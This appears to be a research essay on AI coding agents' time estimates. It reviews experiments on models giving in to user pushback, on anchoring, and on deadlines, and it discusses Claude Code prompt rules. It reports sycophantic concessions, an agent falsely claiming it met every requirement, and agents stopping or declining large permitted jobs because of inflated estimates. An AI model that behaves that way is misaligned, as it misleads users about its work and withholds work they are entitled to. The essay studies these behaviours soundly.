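| Established fact | Water boils at 110 °C | 1.3% | 0–3.6% |
| Puzzle where one clue refutes the user | A house is red | 6.4% | 0–20% |
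| Simultaneous equations | A wrong solution | 6.4% | 0–15% |
| Puzzle where 4 to 16 clues are needed | The Dane owns the dog | 29.7% | 10.5–57.8% |
| Quantity nobody knows | A galaxy has exactly 49 billion stars | 8.0% | 0–35.6% |
| Contested policy | A position on abortion law | 13.1% | 0.4–51.4% |
| Personal choice | A warm bath rather than a slow walk | 77.0% | 38.6–99.5% |

Solving eight equations with eight unknowns is laborious, but a model can show that a solution is wrong by substituting it into a single equation. Models rarely accepted the user's wrong solution to these equations, based on an average calculated by adding up the published counts for each model. On puzzles where it takes 12 or 16 clues to rule out the user's answer, they accepted it 48% of the time. The work needed to check the user's claim therefore seems to matter more than the difficulty of the question.

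The style of pressure made little difference. Models gave in 15.0% of the time to plain repetition, 12.9% to bad arguments and 13.2% to emotional appeals. Yang and colleagues compared the effects of the kind of question, the AI model answering and the style of pressure by leaving each out of a statistical model and recording the fall in McFadden's R², a measure of how well the statistical model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The full model scored 0.523. The score fell by 0.485 without the kind of question, by 0.139 without the AI model and by 0.009 without the style of pressure.

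In 84% of the conversations that ended with the model giving in, it did so after the user's first push. This fits the anecdotes, in which the agent shortens its estimate at the first complaint.

On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they could not. Most of these concessions came from models that could not reliably solve the puzzle. Two of the models were also run at maximum reasoning, and their concession rates on these puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to zero for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both solved nearly every puzzle at that setting before the user objected. Sonnet's drop is somewhat inflated because some of its longest attempts exceeded the token limit and were left out of the results. In conversations with results at both settings, its concession rate fell by 7.8 percentage points.

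### What this predicts for a schedule

An agent that has not started work has almost no way to check a user's claim that its estimate is too long, because it usually has no record of how long similar tasks took it. If agents give in more readily when an answer is harder to check, a user's objection should change a time estimate at least as easily as it changes an answer to one of the hardest puzzles.

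When a user objects, more reasoning should do less to keep a time estimate from changing than it did for the puzzle answers. A model that thinks for long enough can solve a puzzle from its clues, but a feature request doesn't include the agent's runtime. The forecasts in AgentTime were well off even at maximum reasoning effort.

When asked about quantities nobody can check, such as the number of stars in a little-studied galaxy, models accepted the user's figure only 8% of the time, which is evidence against this view. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training against stating falsehoods with false precision. A model could hold firm on these questions by replying that nobody knows, but an agent that has already written "three weeks" in a plan can't easily fall back on that reply. The graders also counted a reply as holding firm if it offered an estimate while saying the true value was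 unknown, so a model could have moved its guess towards the user's number without being recorded as conceding. The rate also varied widely between models, from 35.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to zero for Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Schedules are somewhat like personal choices, where models gave in most. No obvious rule from training stops an agent from revising a plan, and agreeing has no immediate downside for it. But whether to take a bath or a walk is up to the user, so a model that goes along with the user's preference has hardly made a mistake. How long a database change takes doesn't depend on what the user wants to hear, so 77% is probably too high an estimate of how often agents give in on schedules.

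Users in these conversations also named the answer they wanted, whereas a user who complains about a schedule often says only that it is too long, which leaves the agent to choose the new number.

### An estimate called too high

The closest experiment to a user objecting to a time estimate is about auditing. In Wang (2026), *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, models estimated an amount of money and were then told, without evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. In one case, a manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for customers who would not pay their bills, while past experience suggested about $1.95 million. The model played a senior associate at the audit firm and estimated how much the manufacturer should have set aside. The next message told it that someone disagreed and that "No further information or documents are provided."

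The objection came from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer. Wang used six cases and twelve settings, each combining a model with a reasoning level, and collected 9,050 second answers. Shifts are percentages of the gap between the company's figure and the expected one, so a 10% shift in the example is $110,000. The number in brackets is the share of trials in which the estimate changed at all.

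| | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | Outside reviewer: "too high" | Finance chief: "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 (0%) | +8 (8%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 (17%) | +16 (94%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 (11%) | +10 (44%) | −1 (6%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 (75%) | +30 (100%) | −2 (14%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 (94%) | +30 (100%) | −20 (64%) | −12 (42%) |
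| Gemma 4, reasoning off | −52 (100%) | +39 (100%) | −45 (94%) | 0 (0%) |
| Gemma 4, reasoning on | −59 (100%) | +77 (100%) | −57 (94%) | +3 (8%) |

None of these models changed its estimate much when neutrally asked to confirm or revise it, so the shifts are mostly reactions to the objection. The table leaves out two settings of another model, Qwen3.8, because their estimates drifted by about 15% of the gap even after the neutral request.

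The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 often raised an estimate that the partner called too low but rarely lowered one that the partner called too high. Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved both ways. A larger reserve is the cautious choice for an auditor, as a longer schedule is for a developer. If the pattern carried over to coding, an agent running on GPT-6 or Opus 5.5 would readily lengthen its schedule but resist shortening it, which is the opposite of what users describe. It may not carry over, because the models were playing auditors, who are constantly warned against setting aside too little, and coding assistants have no comparable reason to defend a long schedule.

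Reasoning gave no general protection. GPT-6 Sol behaved similarly with reasoning off, low and high, and Gemma mostly moved further with reasoning on.

The models' responses depended heavily on who objected. When the finance chief called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet did not lower it in any trial. The outside reviewer moved the models about as much as the colleague did, or more. Wang concludes that models discount people with a stake in the result, not outsiders in general. A user who objects to a schedule resembles both the partner, who directs the work, and the finance chief, who would benefit from a lower figure, so it is unclear from the experiment how an agent would respond to that user.

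The shifts were also small compared with the schedule cuts in the anecdotes, where weeks become hours or minutes. In the example, Gemma's 59% shift takes about $650,000 off an estimate of $1.95 million, or a third. Sonnet's 20% shift takes off about a ninth. The company's own figure may have limited the shifts by giving the models an obvious place to stop. But unless pressure works very differently on schedules, the user's displeasure alone probably doesn't explain the much larger cuts there.

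The cases had no correct answer, so Wang could measure how far an estimate moved but not whether it got better. An experimenter could measure both with time forecasts by responding to the same forecast in different ways (calling it too long, calling it too short or neutrally asking for confirmation) and comparing the new forecasts with the agent's natural runtime. As in AgentTime, that runtime should come from a separate session, especially for GPT-6 Astra, which ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the time that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko requested. Tasks where the first forecast was already too short would be the most revealing, because shortening it further would make it less accurate.

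### Whether the aim is to please

Models that give way to an objection are not necessarily trying to win approval. Wang tested this indirectly by adding a career incentive to some of the objections. The partner mentioned that the model was the front runner for promotion, or the finance chief hinted at a job with the client. A model seeking approval should have given way more. In every setting, the models gave way less than when the message contained an irrelevant remark of similar length, with an average difference of 5.8% of the gap. In many answers, the model identified the hint as a threat to the auditor's independence. However, the hints also praised the model's work, and an early version of the irrelevant remark that implied approval had reduced the shifts by itself. The models may have taken praise as a sign that their first estimate was sound.

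In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four current models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions in which the user backed a wrong option. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's claim had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that the models were not tailoring their answers to the reaction they expected. However, the instructions always said that only correctness counted, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user. The result also doesn't rule out preference training as a cause, because a habit learned that way could persist when the user isn't watching.

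The same false claim changed models' answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option. The user still had more influence than a neutral third party with no stated expertise. The researchers conclude that models give too much weight to claims in the conversation generally, including the user's unsupported claims.

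On this view, a model that resists users may just be harder to persuade in general. In one comparison, the model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and on those the new claim supported the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. An agent that keeps its estimate when a user complains may therefore also keep it when the user has good evidence that the estimate is wrong.

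## The view that pushback tells the agent something it lacked

A user who objects to an estimate may be right. In the exchange from *Implementation timeline accuracy*, the user complained, "You are an AI developer", and in doing so told the Replit agent whose working time to estimate. Even an agent with no tendency to please anyone should have changed its estimate after that message. On this view, many revisions that look like giving way are corrections, because the user has supplied a fact that the agent needed.

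### What an objection can add

Another user in the Replit thread was surprised that the agent's instructions did not already make it aware of its situation. But even instructions that tell the agent it is an AI may not settle whose time the user means by "how long". A request for a plan usually doesn't say who will do the work, so an answer in human weeks can be reasonable. Once the user clarifies that the agent will do the work, the agent is answering a different question. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol typically estimated that a skilled human would need three to four times as long as they would, so the clarification can justify a much lower estimate.

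The Replit agent's second estimate fits this account fairly well. The user didn't suggest a figure it could copy, and the new estimate was about twice the time the work took, a smaller error than is typical in AgentTime. But the user's message both clarified the question and demanded a better answer, and we can't tell from a single exchange which of the two the agent responded to.

A regular user may also know more than the agent about how fast it works, because they have watched many of its earlier runs. Someone who had seen Sol stop after about half an hour on a few ProgramBench tasks could have guessed half an hour for the next one and been closer than Sol was after studying the program.

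The user's figure may be wrong too. It can include the user's own breaks, and a user who wants the feature today has a reason to hope it won't take long.

### When a smaller figure is nearer the truth

Almost any cut to an estimate given in weeks makes it more accurate. If the agent forecasts three forty-hour weeks for work that takes eleven minutes, even an estimate of two seconds would be closer, measured as a ratio.

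Cuts are riskier when the agent has answered a direct question about its own time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that most such forecasts were too long, but a cut does not help in all of those cases, because it can overshoot. Dividing a forecast by k brings it closer to the actual time only if

forecast ratio > √k

Halving therefore helps only when the forecast was more than 1.4 times the actual time, and dividing by ten helps only when it was more than 3.2 times. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the published mean ratios and deviations are enough to estimate how often forecasts exceed these thresholds.

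| Share of forecasts that would improve | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent halved them all | about 75% | about 50% | about 45% |
| If it divided them all by 4 | about 65% | about 40% | about 35% |
| If it divided them all by 10 | about 50% | about 25% | about 20% |

The bell curve slightly understates how often Astra's and Fable's forecasts are too long, so the true shares may be a few points higher. Even so, halving every estimate after a complaint would help Sol but do little for the other two. To improve reliably, Astra and Fable would need information about which forecasts to cut, and a user who has seen similar runs could provide it.

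### How far an estimate should move

An agent that hears a different figure from a user has two uncertain estimates of the same quantity. If their errors are independent, the standard way to combine them is to average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Errors in time estimates are usually multiples, such as "three times too long", so the averaging works best on a logarithmic scale:

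log T_combined = (w_agent × log T_agent + w_user × log T_user) / (w_agent + w_user)

Each weight w is the estimate's precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation on the logarithmic scale.

Suppose the agent estimates 120 minutes, with a standard deviation of ln 4 on a log scale. The true time then has about a two in three chance of being within a factor of four of the estimate, between 30 minutes and eight hours. An unbiased estimator with that spread typically misses by a factor of about three, much like the agents in AgentTime. The user's objection implies a time of 30 minutes.

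| | User who has watched similar runs | User who is mostly guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the user's figure | ln 2 | ln 16 |
| Two-in-three range | 15 to 60 minutes | 2 to 480 minutes |
| Weight on the user's figure | 80% | 20% |
| Combined estimate | about 40 minutes | about 91 minutes |

The experienced user's standard deviation is half the agent's, so the user's figure gets four times the weight of the agent's. The guessing user's standard deviation is twice the agent's, which gives the agent's figure four times the weight instead. An agent that drops to 30 minutes in both cases ignores how much each user knows.

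The formula also assumes that neither estimate has a known bias. An agent that has learned its estimates are usually three times the actual duration should cut 120 minutes to 40 before it hears from the user.

Many users say "that's too long" without giving a figure. The complaint is still informative if users tend to be right. If the user is certainly right, the true time is below 120 minutes, and the median of the agent's remaining range is about 47 minutes. If such complaints are right three times out of four, the median is about 66 minutes. If they are right only half the time, the complaint adds no information and the agent should keep its estimate of 120 minutes.

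A bare complaint can therefore justify cutting an estimate by more than half, but not replacing weeks with minutes. The same calculation for three forty-hour weeks gives about 47 hours, even when the user is certainly right. The agent would need a further reason to go much lower, such as learning that the user meant the agent's working time, or it would need to have been far less sure of the original schedule.

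### Whether models weigh what an adviser knows

Researchers have compared language models with this kind of standard, though not on time estimates. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second message then gave the answer of an adviser, described as another language model, and stated the adviser's accuracy, which was between 50% and 100%. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could choose both its answer and its accuracy.

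Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a model should have after hearing the advice. A model that is 80% sure of its answer and hears the opposite from an adviser with 70% accuracy should lower its confidence to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

and keep its answer.

The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, used the information, since it changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate. But it overreacted to disagreement. Its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule when the adviser disagreed, and rose only 1.1 times as far as it should have when the adviser agreed. An average overreaction would lower the confidence of the model in the example from 80% to about 37% and make it switch answers.

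Gemma responded even to advisers who were right only 50% of the time, which is chance level on these two-way questions. When it couldn't see its first answer, it switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%.

In an ordinary conversation, the agent's first estimate stays visible, which seems to make the agent less likely to change it. Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time when its first answer was visible and 85% when it was hidden. After the researchers adjusted for the added confidence from seeing its own answer, Gemma's confidence still fell about twice as far as it should have. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement. Both models are old, and choosing between two latitudes is quite unlike estimating minutes. But the experiment shows that a model can give too much weight to an objection when it comes from another program, which has no obvious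 approval to offer.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measure how much of a shift in a model's answer occurs because the opinion is the user's. They gave models the same problem with no opinion attached, with the opinion of an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion from the user. A third party's opinion is also evidence, so only the extra shift when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy. The models showed this extra shift when forecasting how conversations would end and when judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

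Whether the extra movement made a model less rational depended on whether the model already overreacted or underreacted to evidence. Atwell and colleagues point out that a model that usually underreacts can be right for the wrong reason, because its deference offsets its caution. Similarly, an agent that shortens its time estimate after every complaint may end up close to the right answer because its first estimate was too long.

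Who gives the information can also affect how much a model changes its answer. According to *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), human experts influence models more than other language models do. A user who claims to have watched earlier runs might therefore change an estimate more than another agent would by offering the same figure. That would be reasonable only if the claim were true, which the agent usually cannot check.

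### A number that pulls without persuading

Anchoring differs from both deference and learning because a number can shift an estimate toward itself even when the agent neither wants to please its source nor has reason to believe it. In the classic demonstration, people spun a rigged wheel of fortune before estimating what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Their median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

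Software developers are just as susceptible to anchoring. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) covers 65 papers, and anchoring appears in 26 of them, more than any other bias. In one of the larger experiments, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018, *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*) asked 410 professionals how many lines of code they had written per hour on their last project. They first asked half of them whether the figure was greater than 1, and the other half whether it was less than 200.

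Among developers with no special preparation, the median answer was 10 lines an hour after the low number and 100 after the high one. Developers who planned a 1,000-line feature at those rates would allow 100 hours or 10. A workshop of two to three hours on biases, held just before the question, lowered the median after the high number from 100 to 30 but left the other median at 10. (These medians leave out three countries, because productivity estimates differed widely between countries and the workshop had not been spread evenly among them.)

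Other experiments more closely resemble a user objecting to a schedule. Shepperd and colleagues describe one in which developers learned how long a customer expected the work to take and were warned that the customer had no competence in such predictions. The expectation strongly affected their estimates, though the developers said it had affected them little or not at all. In another experiment, the customer admitted having no experience and added, "I guess this will take about two months to finish". That figure also strongly affected the estimates.

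People may respond to such a number because they are used to treating what others say as relevant, in which case anchoring overlaps with learning from the user. Or they may start from the number and adjust too little, or the number may bring matching examples to mind. Shepperd and colleagues note that all three explanations have some support. They also point out that a competent project leader's guess is a sensible starting point, so an estimate that moves towards someone else's number is not necessarily worse.

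Language models show similar effects. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models pairs of nearly identical management decisions. In the anchoring test, one version began with a question such as whether the manager intended to allocate more than 87% of a budget. The researchers found all 30 biases they tested for, including anchoring, in at least some of the models.

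A number in the prompt seems to affect a model's answer more when the model has little other information. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) measured this effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on an index where 0 means the number has no effect and 1 means the model essentially repeats it. People score about 0.49. The model scored 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Bose notes that the second result may not be a bias, because the number was the only information the model had.

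An agent's knowledge of its own working time lies between these extremes. Bose did not test questions where the model has partial knowledge, so the results don't show how far a user's suggestion of 30 minutes would pull an estimate of 120 minutes. Confidence may matter as well as knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while unconfident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. If this holds for time estimates, a user's number could pull an unsure agent away from a good forecast.

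The agent's own first estimate may be an anchor too. *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?* (2021) suggests that requirements that no longer applied raised people's effort estimates by anchoring them. An agent that has written "three weeks" still has that figure in its context when it revises, which might keep the second estimate too long. This could explain why the Replit agent's new figure was still twice the actual time. Anchoring could not explain the drop from a human schedule to minutes, since the user had named no lower number.

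Agents also seem to pick up times from one another. The AgentTime project's early analysis of AI Village compared agents' reports of how long they had been working. After an agent noticed a peer's estimate, its next guess was within 2 minutes of that estimate, versus 19 minutes in matched controls. In one case, an agent reported "80+ minutes" of work when 74 minutes had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third soon adopted it.

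This copying could be anchoring or deference, but it could also be a sensible use of information. An agent that has not checked a clock may do well to copy a peer that might have, and "80+" was not far from the truth. The observation therefore shows that a figure can spread between agents, but not why. The agents were also reporting past time rather than forecasting.

### A test that would separate the readings

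Deference, anchoring and learning predict different responses when someone questions a forecast. An experimenter could compare them by asking for a forecast with AgentTime's question, copying the session several times and sending a different reply in each copy. Checking the forecasts against the agent's natural runtime, preferably measured over several runs, would show which replies improved the forecast.

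| Reply to the forecast | If the agent defers | If numbers anchor it | If it learns from information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | May move, in no set direction | Hardly moves | Hardly moves |
| "That's too long" | Shortens it, whether or not it was too long | Stays close to its first figure | Shortens it only as far as the user's record justifies |
| "That's too short" | Lengthens it by a similar factor | Stays close to its first figure | Lengthens it only as far as the user's record justifies |
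| "I mean your own working time, not a developer's" | Hardly moves | Hardly moves | Shortens it if it had estimated for a person |
| A log of its past runs on similar tasks | Hardly moves | Moves towards the numbers in the log | Moves, and its errors shrink |
| An irrelevant number, such as a meeting in 30 minutes | Hardly moves | Moves towards the number | Hardly moves |

The benchmark in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also includes numbers irrelevant to the question. The log needs its own control, because its numbers could act as anchors. The experimenter could show some copies of the agent the same log with the times attached to the wrong tasks, and a note explaining this. If the scrambled log changed the forecasts as much as the real one did, the agent would be responding to the numbers rather than learning from the record.

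The clarification works best with a request for a plan, since AgentTime's question is already about "you". To score the plans, the experimenter would also need natural runtimes for the features in them.

It would not be enough to check whether the average error shrinks, because a blanket cut can achieve that when most forecasts are too long. A better analysis would relate each change to the correction that the forecast needed:

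log(second forecast / first forecast) = a + c × log(actual time / first forecast)

Here *a* is the part of the change that is the same for every task, and *c* is the share of the needed correction that the agent makes. An agent that halves every forecast has a *c* of 0, while one that corrects every forecast perfectly has a *c* of 1 and an *a* of 0.

Some of the improvement after an objection can come from chance. If a first forecast happens to be unusually long for that agent, a new one will probably be shorter, and so often closer to the actual time, even if the agent has learned nothing. The experimenter should therefore also ask some copies of the agent for a new forecast without objecting, and count only the improvement beyond theirs.

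An agent's response to a bare complaint is also hard to interpret. An experimenter might say "too long" about randomly chosen estimates, but the agent would not know that the choice was random. Real users who complain are often right, so some revision would be reasonable. The design from Kumaran and colleagues solves this by stating the adviser's record. If the experimenter tells the agent that the person's complaints about such estimates have been right half the time, the agent should not change its estimate, and if they have been right nine times out of ten, it should change it a lot. Adding the third-party condition from Atwell and colleagues would show whether the agent changes its estimate more because the complaint comes from the user.

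Nobody appears to have published such a test. AgentTime includes the forecasts and the natural runtimes but has no condition in which a user objects. Kumaran and colleagues varied the adviser's accuracy, but they asked about cities rather than task durations.

The most expensive part of the experiment, the natural runs, has already been done. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put the cost of model access for those runs at about $10,000, and they have released the data. An experimenter who used the same three agents could reuse the runtimes and would mainly pay for short conversations, at least for the replies that concern direct forecasts. If individual changes typically varied by a factor of two, using all 222 tasks would give the average change after each reply to within about 10%.

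## What wrong estimates do to the work, and what helps

Users who know that an agent's schedules are far too long can ignore them, as the developer in the usual complaint did by typing "go". If the agent then does the same work it would have done with an accurate estimate, the error is cosmetic. But the agent may also use the estimate to decide how much to attempt and when to stop.

### Acting on a wrong estimate

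In the blog post *coding agents sense of time*, Monperrus argues that agents that overestimate the effort a task needs stop too soon, because they decide whether to carry on by comparing the remaining effort with the remaining budget. One agent finishes the first phase of a plan in four minutes, then asks permission to start a second phase of "1-2 weeks" that would take ninety seconds. Another calls a full refactoring too big for the session and makes a quick local patch instead. Monperrus thinks this affects the most valuable jobs most, because agents go ahead with work they estimate in hours and decline work they estimate in weeks. Users then reinforce the habit by approving only the next phase.

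As a formula, the agent carries on if

forecast ratio × actual time remaining < time available

An agent with an hour available and a forecast ratio of 3 would turn down any task that actually takes more than 20 minutes. At a ratio of 40, the figure Monperrus uses, it would turn down any task that takes more than a minute and a half.

The argument assumes that the agent is working to a time limit, which many requests don't mention, and that the limit is in real time. If the agent judges both the job and the session by human standards, it makes the same error in both, and the errors partly cancel. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor also shouldn't affect the choice between a thorough fix and a quick patch, since it doesn't change how long one takes relative to the other. A ratio of 40 comes from project plans, while the direct forecasts in AgentTime had average ratios between 1.3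 and 3.

Needless questions are easier to explain, because an agent may ask before any job that looks large, with or without a limit.

Monperrus doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Agents could also pause between phases because the plans in their training text include pauses, or because they've been instructed to check with the user. Inflated estimates evidently don't always stop an agent. In one of Monperrus's own examples, Stark's Claude Code badly overestimated its work but still ran unsupervised for 39 minutes and produced eight finished features and more than 100 tests.

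### What a deadline does to the code

One developer found the estimates "annoying but easy to ignore" until deadlines seemed to make the agent's work worse. In *Claude Code in a Crunch*, subaud (2026) tested this by having Claude Code write three small programs: a URL shortener, a parser for tables in text files, and a rate limiter, which caps how often a user can call a service. The control prompt included "There's no rush. Build it well." The deadline prompt mentioned a customer demo the next morning and added, "We need this shipped TODAY. You have limited time." For the URL shortener, a third prompt combined the deadline with four rules, such as never dropping features and never skipping tests. subaud ran each version twice, which gave fourteen programs, and had another AI agent review them without knowing which prompt had produced which.

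| | Control: time | Control: score | Deadline: time | Deadline: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL shortener, first round | 110 s | 9 | 85 s | 5.5 |
| URL shortener, second round | 63 s | 8 | 300 s | 5.5 |
| Table parser, first round | 103 s | 8.3 | 103 s | 7 |
| Table parser, second round | 384 s | 8.8 | 720 s | 6.5 |
| Rate limiter, first round | 164 s | 8.7 | 88 s | 7.5 |
| Rate limiter, second round | 240 s | 9 | 420 s | 8.2 |

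Scores are out of ten, and the table parser's scores are averages of the reviewer's four marks. The agents always estimated between 25 and 45 minutes, which was 2 to 29 times as long as the work took.

The deadline version scored lower than the control in all six pairs. If the reviewer had been equally likely to prefer either version, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 64. In one case, the agent left out required support for continuing a table cell on the next line, then reported that it had implemented all six requirements. The bugs differed between rounds, so the deadline didn't lead to the same shortcut each time.

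The agents also did not reliably save time. In the first round, the deadline versions took 276 seconds in total and the controls took 377. In the second, the deadline versions took 1,440 seconds, about twice as long as the controls, and still scored lower.

The experiment is small, and an AI reviewer provided all the scores. The control prompt, unlike the deadline prompt, asked the agent to build the program well, so some of the gap may come from that request rather than the urgency. The severity of the bugs is also partly a matter of judgement. Two faults that subaud lists against deadline versions also appeared in the versions with rules, where subaud treats them as minor. These were an error where the program should have returned nothing and web addresses left in a non-standard form.

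subaud suggests that bad estimates make the problem worse, because the agent can't tell a tight deadline from an easy one. But the agents expected to need at most 45 minutes, and the prompt gave them until the end of the day. Even by their own inflated estimates they had plenty of time. The urgent wording itself probably changed their work, and an accurate estimate might not have helped. An experimenter could check by adding "this will take you about two minutes" to the deadline prompt.

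The four rules seem to have recovered most of the lost quality. The two URL shorteners written under a deadline with the rules scored 7.75 and 8.75, an average of 8.25, compared with 8.5 for the controls and 5.5 for the deadline alone. subaud calls the versions with rules the cleanest in both rounds, but the control scored higher in the first. The rules are an easy precaution, but there is very little evidence for them, since subaud tried them on only one of the three tasks.

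Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) studied deadlines in negotiations between models and varied what they told the models about the deadline. According to Monperrus, the models kept to deadlines given in turns but ignored the same deadlines given in minutes. A model can count the turns in its transcript but can't see minutes pass. Negotiation is very different from programming, but the result fits with subaud's. In both cases the models responded to what they could read, whether a number of turns or the word "urgent", and not to how much time they had left.

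### Forbidding the estimate

A developer can also tell the agent not to give time estimates, as one user in the Replit thread recommends. Anthropic did this in Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends before the user's message. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy from 9 December 2025, has a section headed "Planning without timelines" that tells the model to set out concrete steps and never to suggest timelines like "this will take 2-3 weeks". The prompt also addresses the model's tendency to give way when a user objects. It puts accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user and tells the model to avoid phrases such as "You're absolutely right".

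By version 2.1.50, released on 20 February 2026, Anthropic had widened the rule. *Claude Code*, a third-party description, reports that the model was now told never to estimate how long tasks would take, "whether for your own work or for users planning their projects", and not even to say "this is a quick fix". *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, an undated copy from a session with the model Sonnet 4.6, has a milder version that starts with "Avoid" instead of "Never" and no longer mentions "You're absolutely right".

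The rule then seems to disappear. Piebald, a software company, extracts the parts of the prompt from each release and publishes a list of them. Its list for 17 April 2026 has no part about time estimates, and the instructions on doing tasks in the 22 June edition of Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* have nothing about them either.

In July, Anthropic cut the prompt much further. Its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of it for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Anthropic's explanation is that newer models have better judgement and need fewer rules. Smaller models may still receive more instructions. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* found a short prompt for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but a full 2,094-word prompt for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Neither account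 mentions time estimates. Anthropic had probably dropped the rule by mid-April 2026. There is no sign that it has come back, but the wording since the July cut is unconfirmed.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Claude Code with and without the rule. The rule may have helped, since Monperrus's two main examples of absurd schedules come from articles published in May and August 2026, after it was apparently gone. But Anthropic presumably wrote the rule because Claude Code was already producing such schedules in 2025, and the Replit complaints concern a different product.

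A ban on time estimates, even if agents always obeyed it, would only remove the number from the plan. If Monperrus is right that agents act on their estimates, an agent could still decline a large job because of a wrong estimate, and the user wouldn't see the figure that would have alerted them. The February version also ruled out estimates that users may want, such as how long a project would take their own team. Banning "You're absolutely right" has a similar weakness, since an agent can cut an estimate from three weeks to two days without using the phrase. The more general instruction to value accuracy over agreement targets the behaviour itself, but nobody seems to have tested its effect on time estimates either.

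### Telling the agent to carry on

If the harm comes from agents stopping early and asking too often, developers can write instructions about those behaviors directly. The prompt for Sonnet 4.6 tells Claude Code that it helps users finish ambitious tasks and should defer to the user on whether a task is too large. Piebald's June list still includes a part with that content, so Anthropic kept it after apparently dropping the rule about estimates. The instruction indirectly supports Monperrus, because Anthropic would have had little reason to write it if Claude Code never hesitated over or refused large tasks, but it doesn't show that time estimates were the cause.

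Another instruction discourages needless questions. Anthropic includes it only in some setups, and Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, found it on a personal computer but not in a work account. It tells the model that the user isn't watching, that questions such as "Shall I…?" will hold up the work, and that it should "proceed without asking" when an action is reversible and follows from the original request.

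Milco went looking for it after a week in which Claude Code kept starting on work nobody had approved. Milco was in fact watching, and wrote a counter-instruction telling the agent to stop whenever the user's intention was unclear. Milco and Monperrus disagree less than it appears, because Monperrus objects to questions an agent asks because a job seems like a lot of work, but accepts uncertainty about what to do as a good reason to ask. An instruction could tell the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but not merely because the work looks long. Neither this instruction nor the two existing ones have been tested publicly.

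### Steps, rates, clocks and logs

Monperrus recommends several other remedies but reports no tests of them.

One possible remedy is to have the agent estimate in files changed, tool calls or tokens instead of hours, because it has learned human schedules in hours. The evidence on tokens is discouraging, since the models that Bai and colleagues tested predicted too few. Files and tool calls are more promising. A user can check a list of files against the plan, and the negotiation result suggests that models are better at handling limits they can count than limits in minutes. But a user deciding whether to wait or go to lunch still has to convert "twelve files" into a time.

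Monperrus also suggests giving the agent an explicit conversion rate, for example that a task a human would estimate at one week takes it about ten minutes. For a forty-hour week, that means dividing the estimate by 240. This works well for the eleven-minute feature, where a three-week estimate becomes half an hour. But the estimate of three to four weeks for Kjosbakken's chatbot feature becomes 30 to 40 minutes, and that feature took a day. The rate would also overcorrect the answers to direct questions. Fable 5's and Sol's estimates for a skilled human were very roughly 10 to 20 times as long as the agents took, so dividing them by 240 would give forecasts more than ten times too short. No single rate fits all of these cases, and Monperrus points out that any fixed number goes out of date when the model is upgraded.

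The harness could instead supply the time. Monperrus proposes adding a line to every turn that gives the length of the session so far, the duration of the last tool call and the time since the previous message. This should help an agent report how long it has been working, since agents with an elapsed-time tool reported this almost exactly. It is less likely to help an agent predict how long the rest of the job will take. Cheng and colleagues also found that models often fail to use the timestamps they have.

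A harness also cannot interrupt a model while it is thinking, because it can add text only between the model's responses. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 to work on a chemistry question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting from there and answered after 15 minutes. A harness that displayed the session's true start time could have corrected the counting, but it could not have cut short the ten minutes of thinking.

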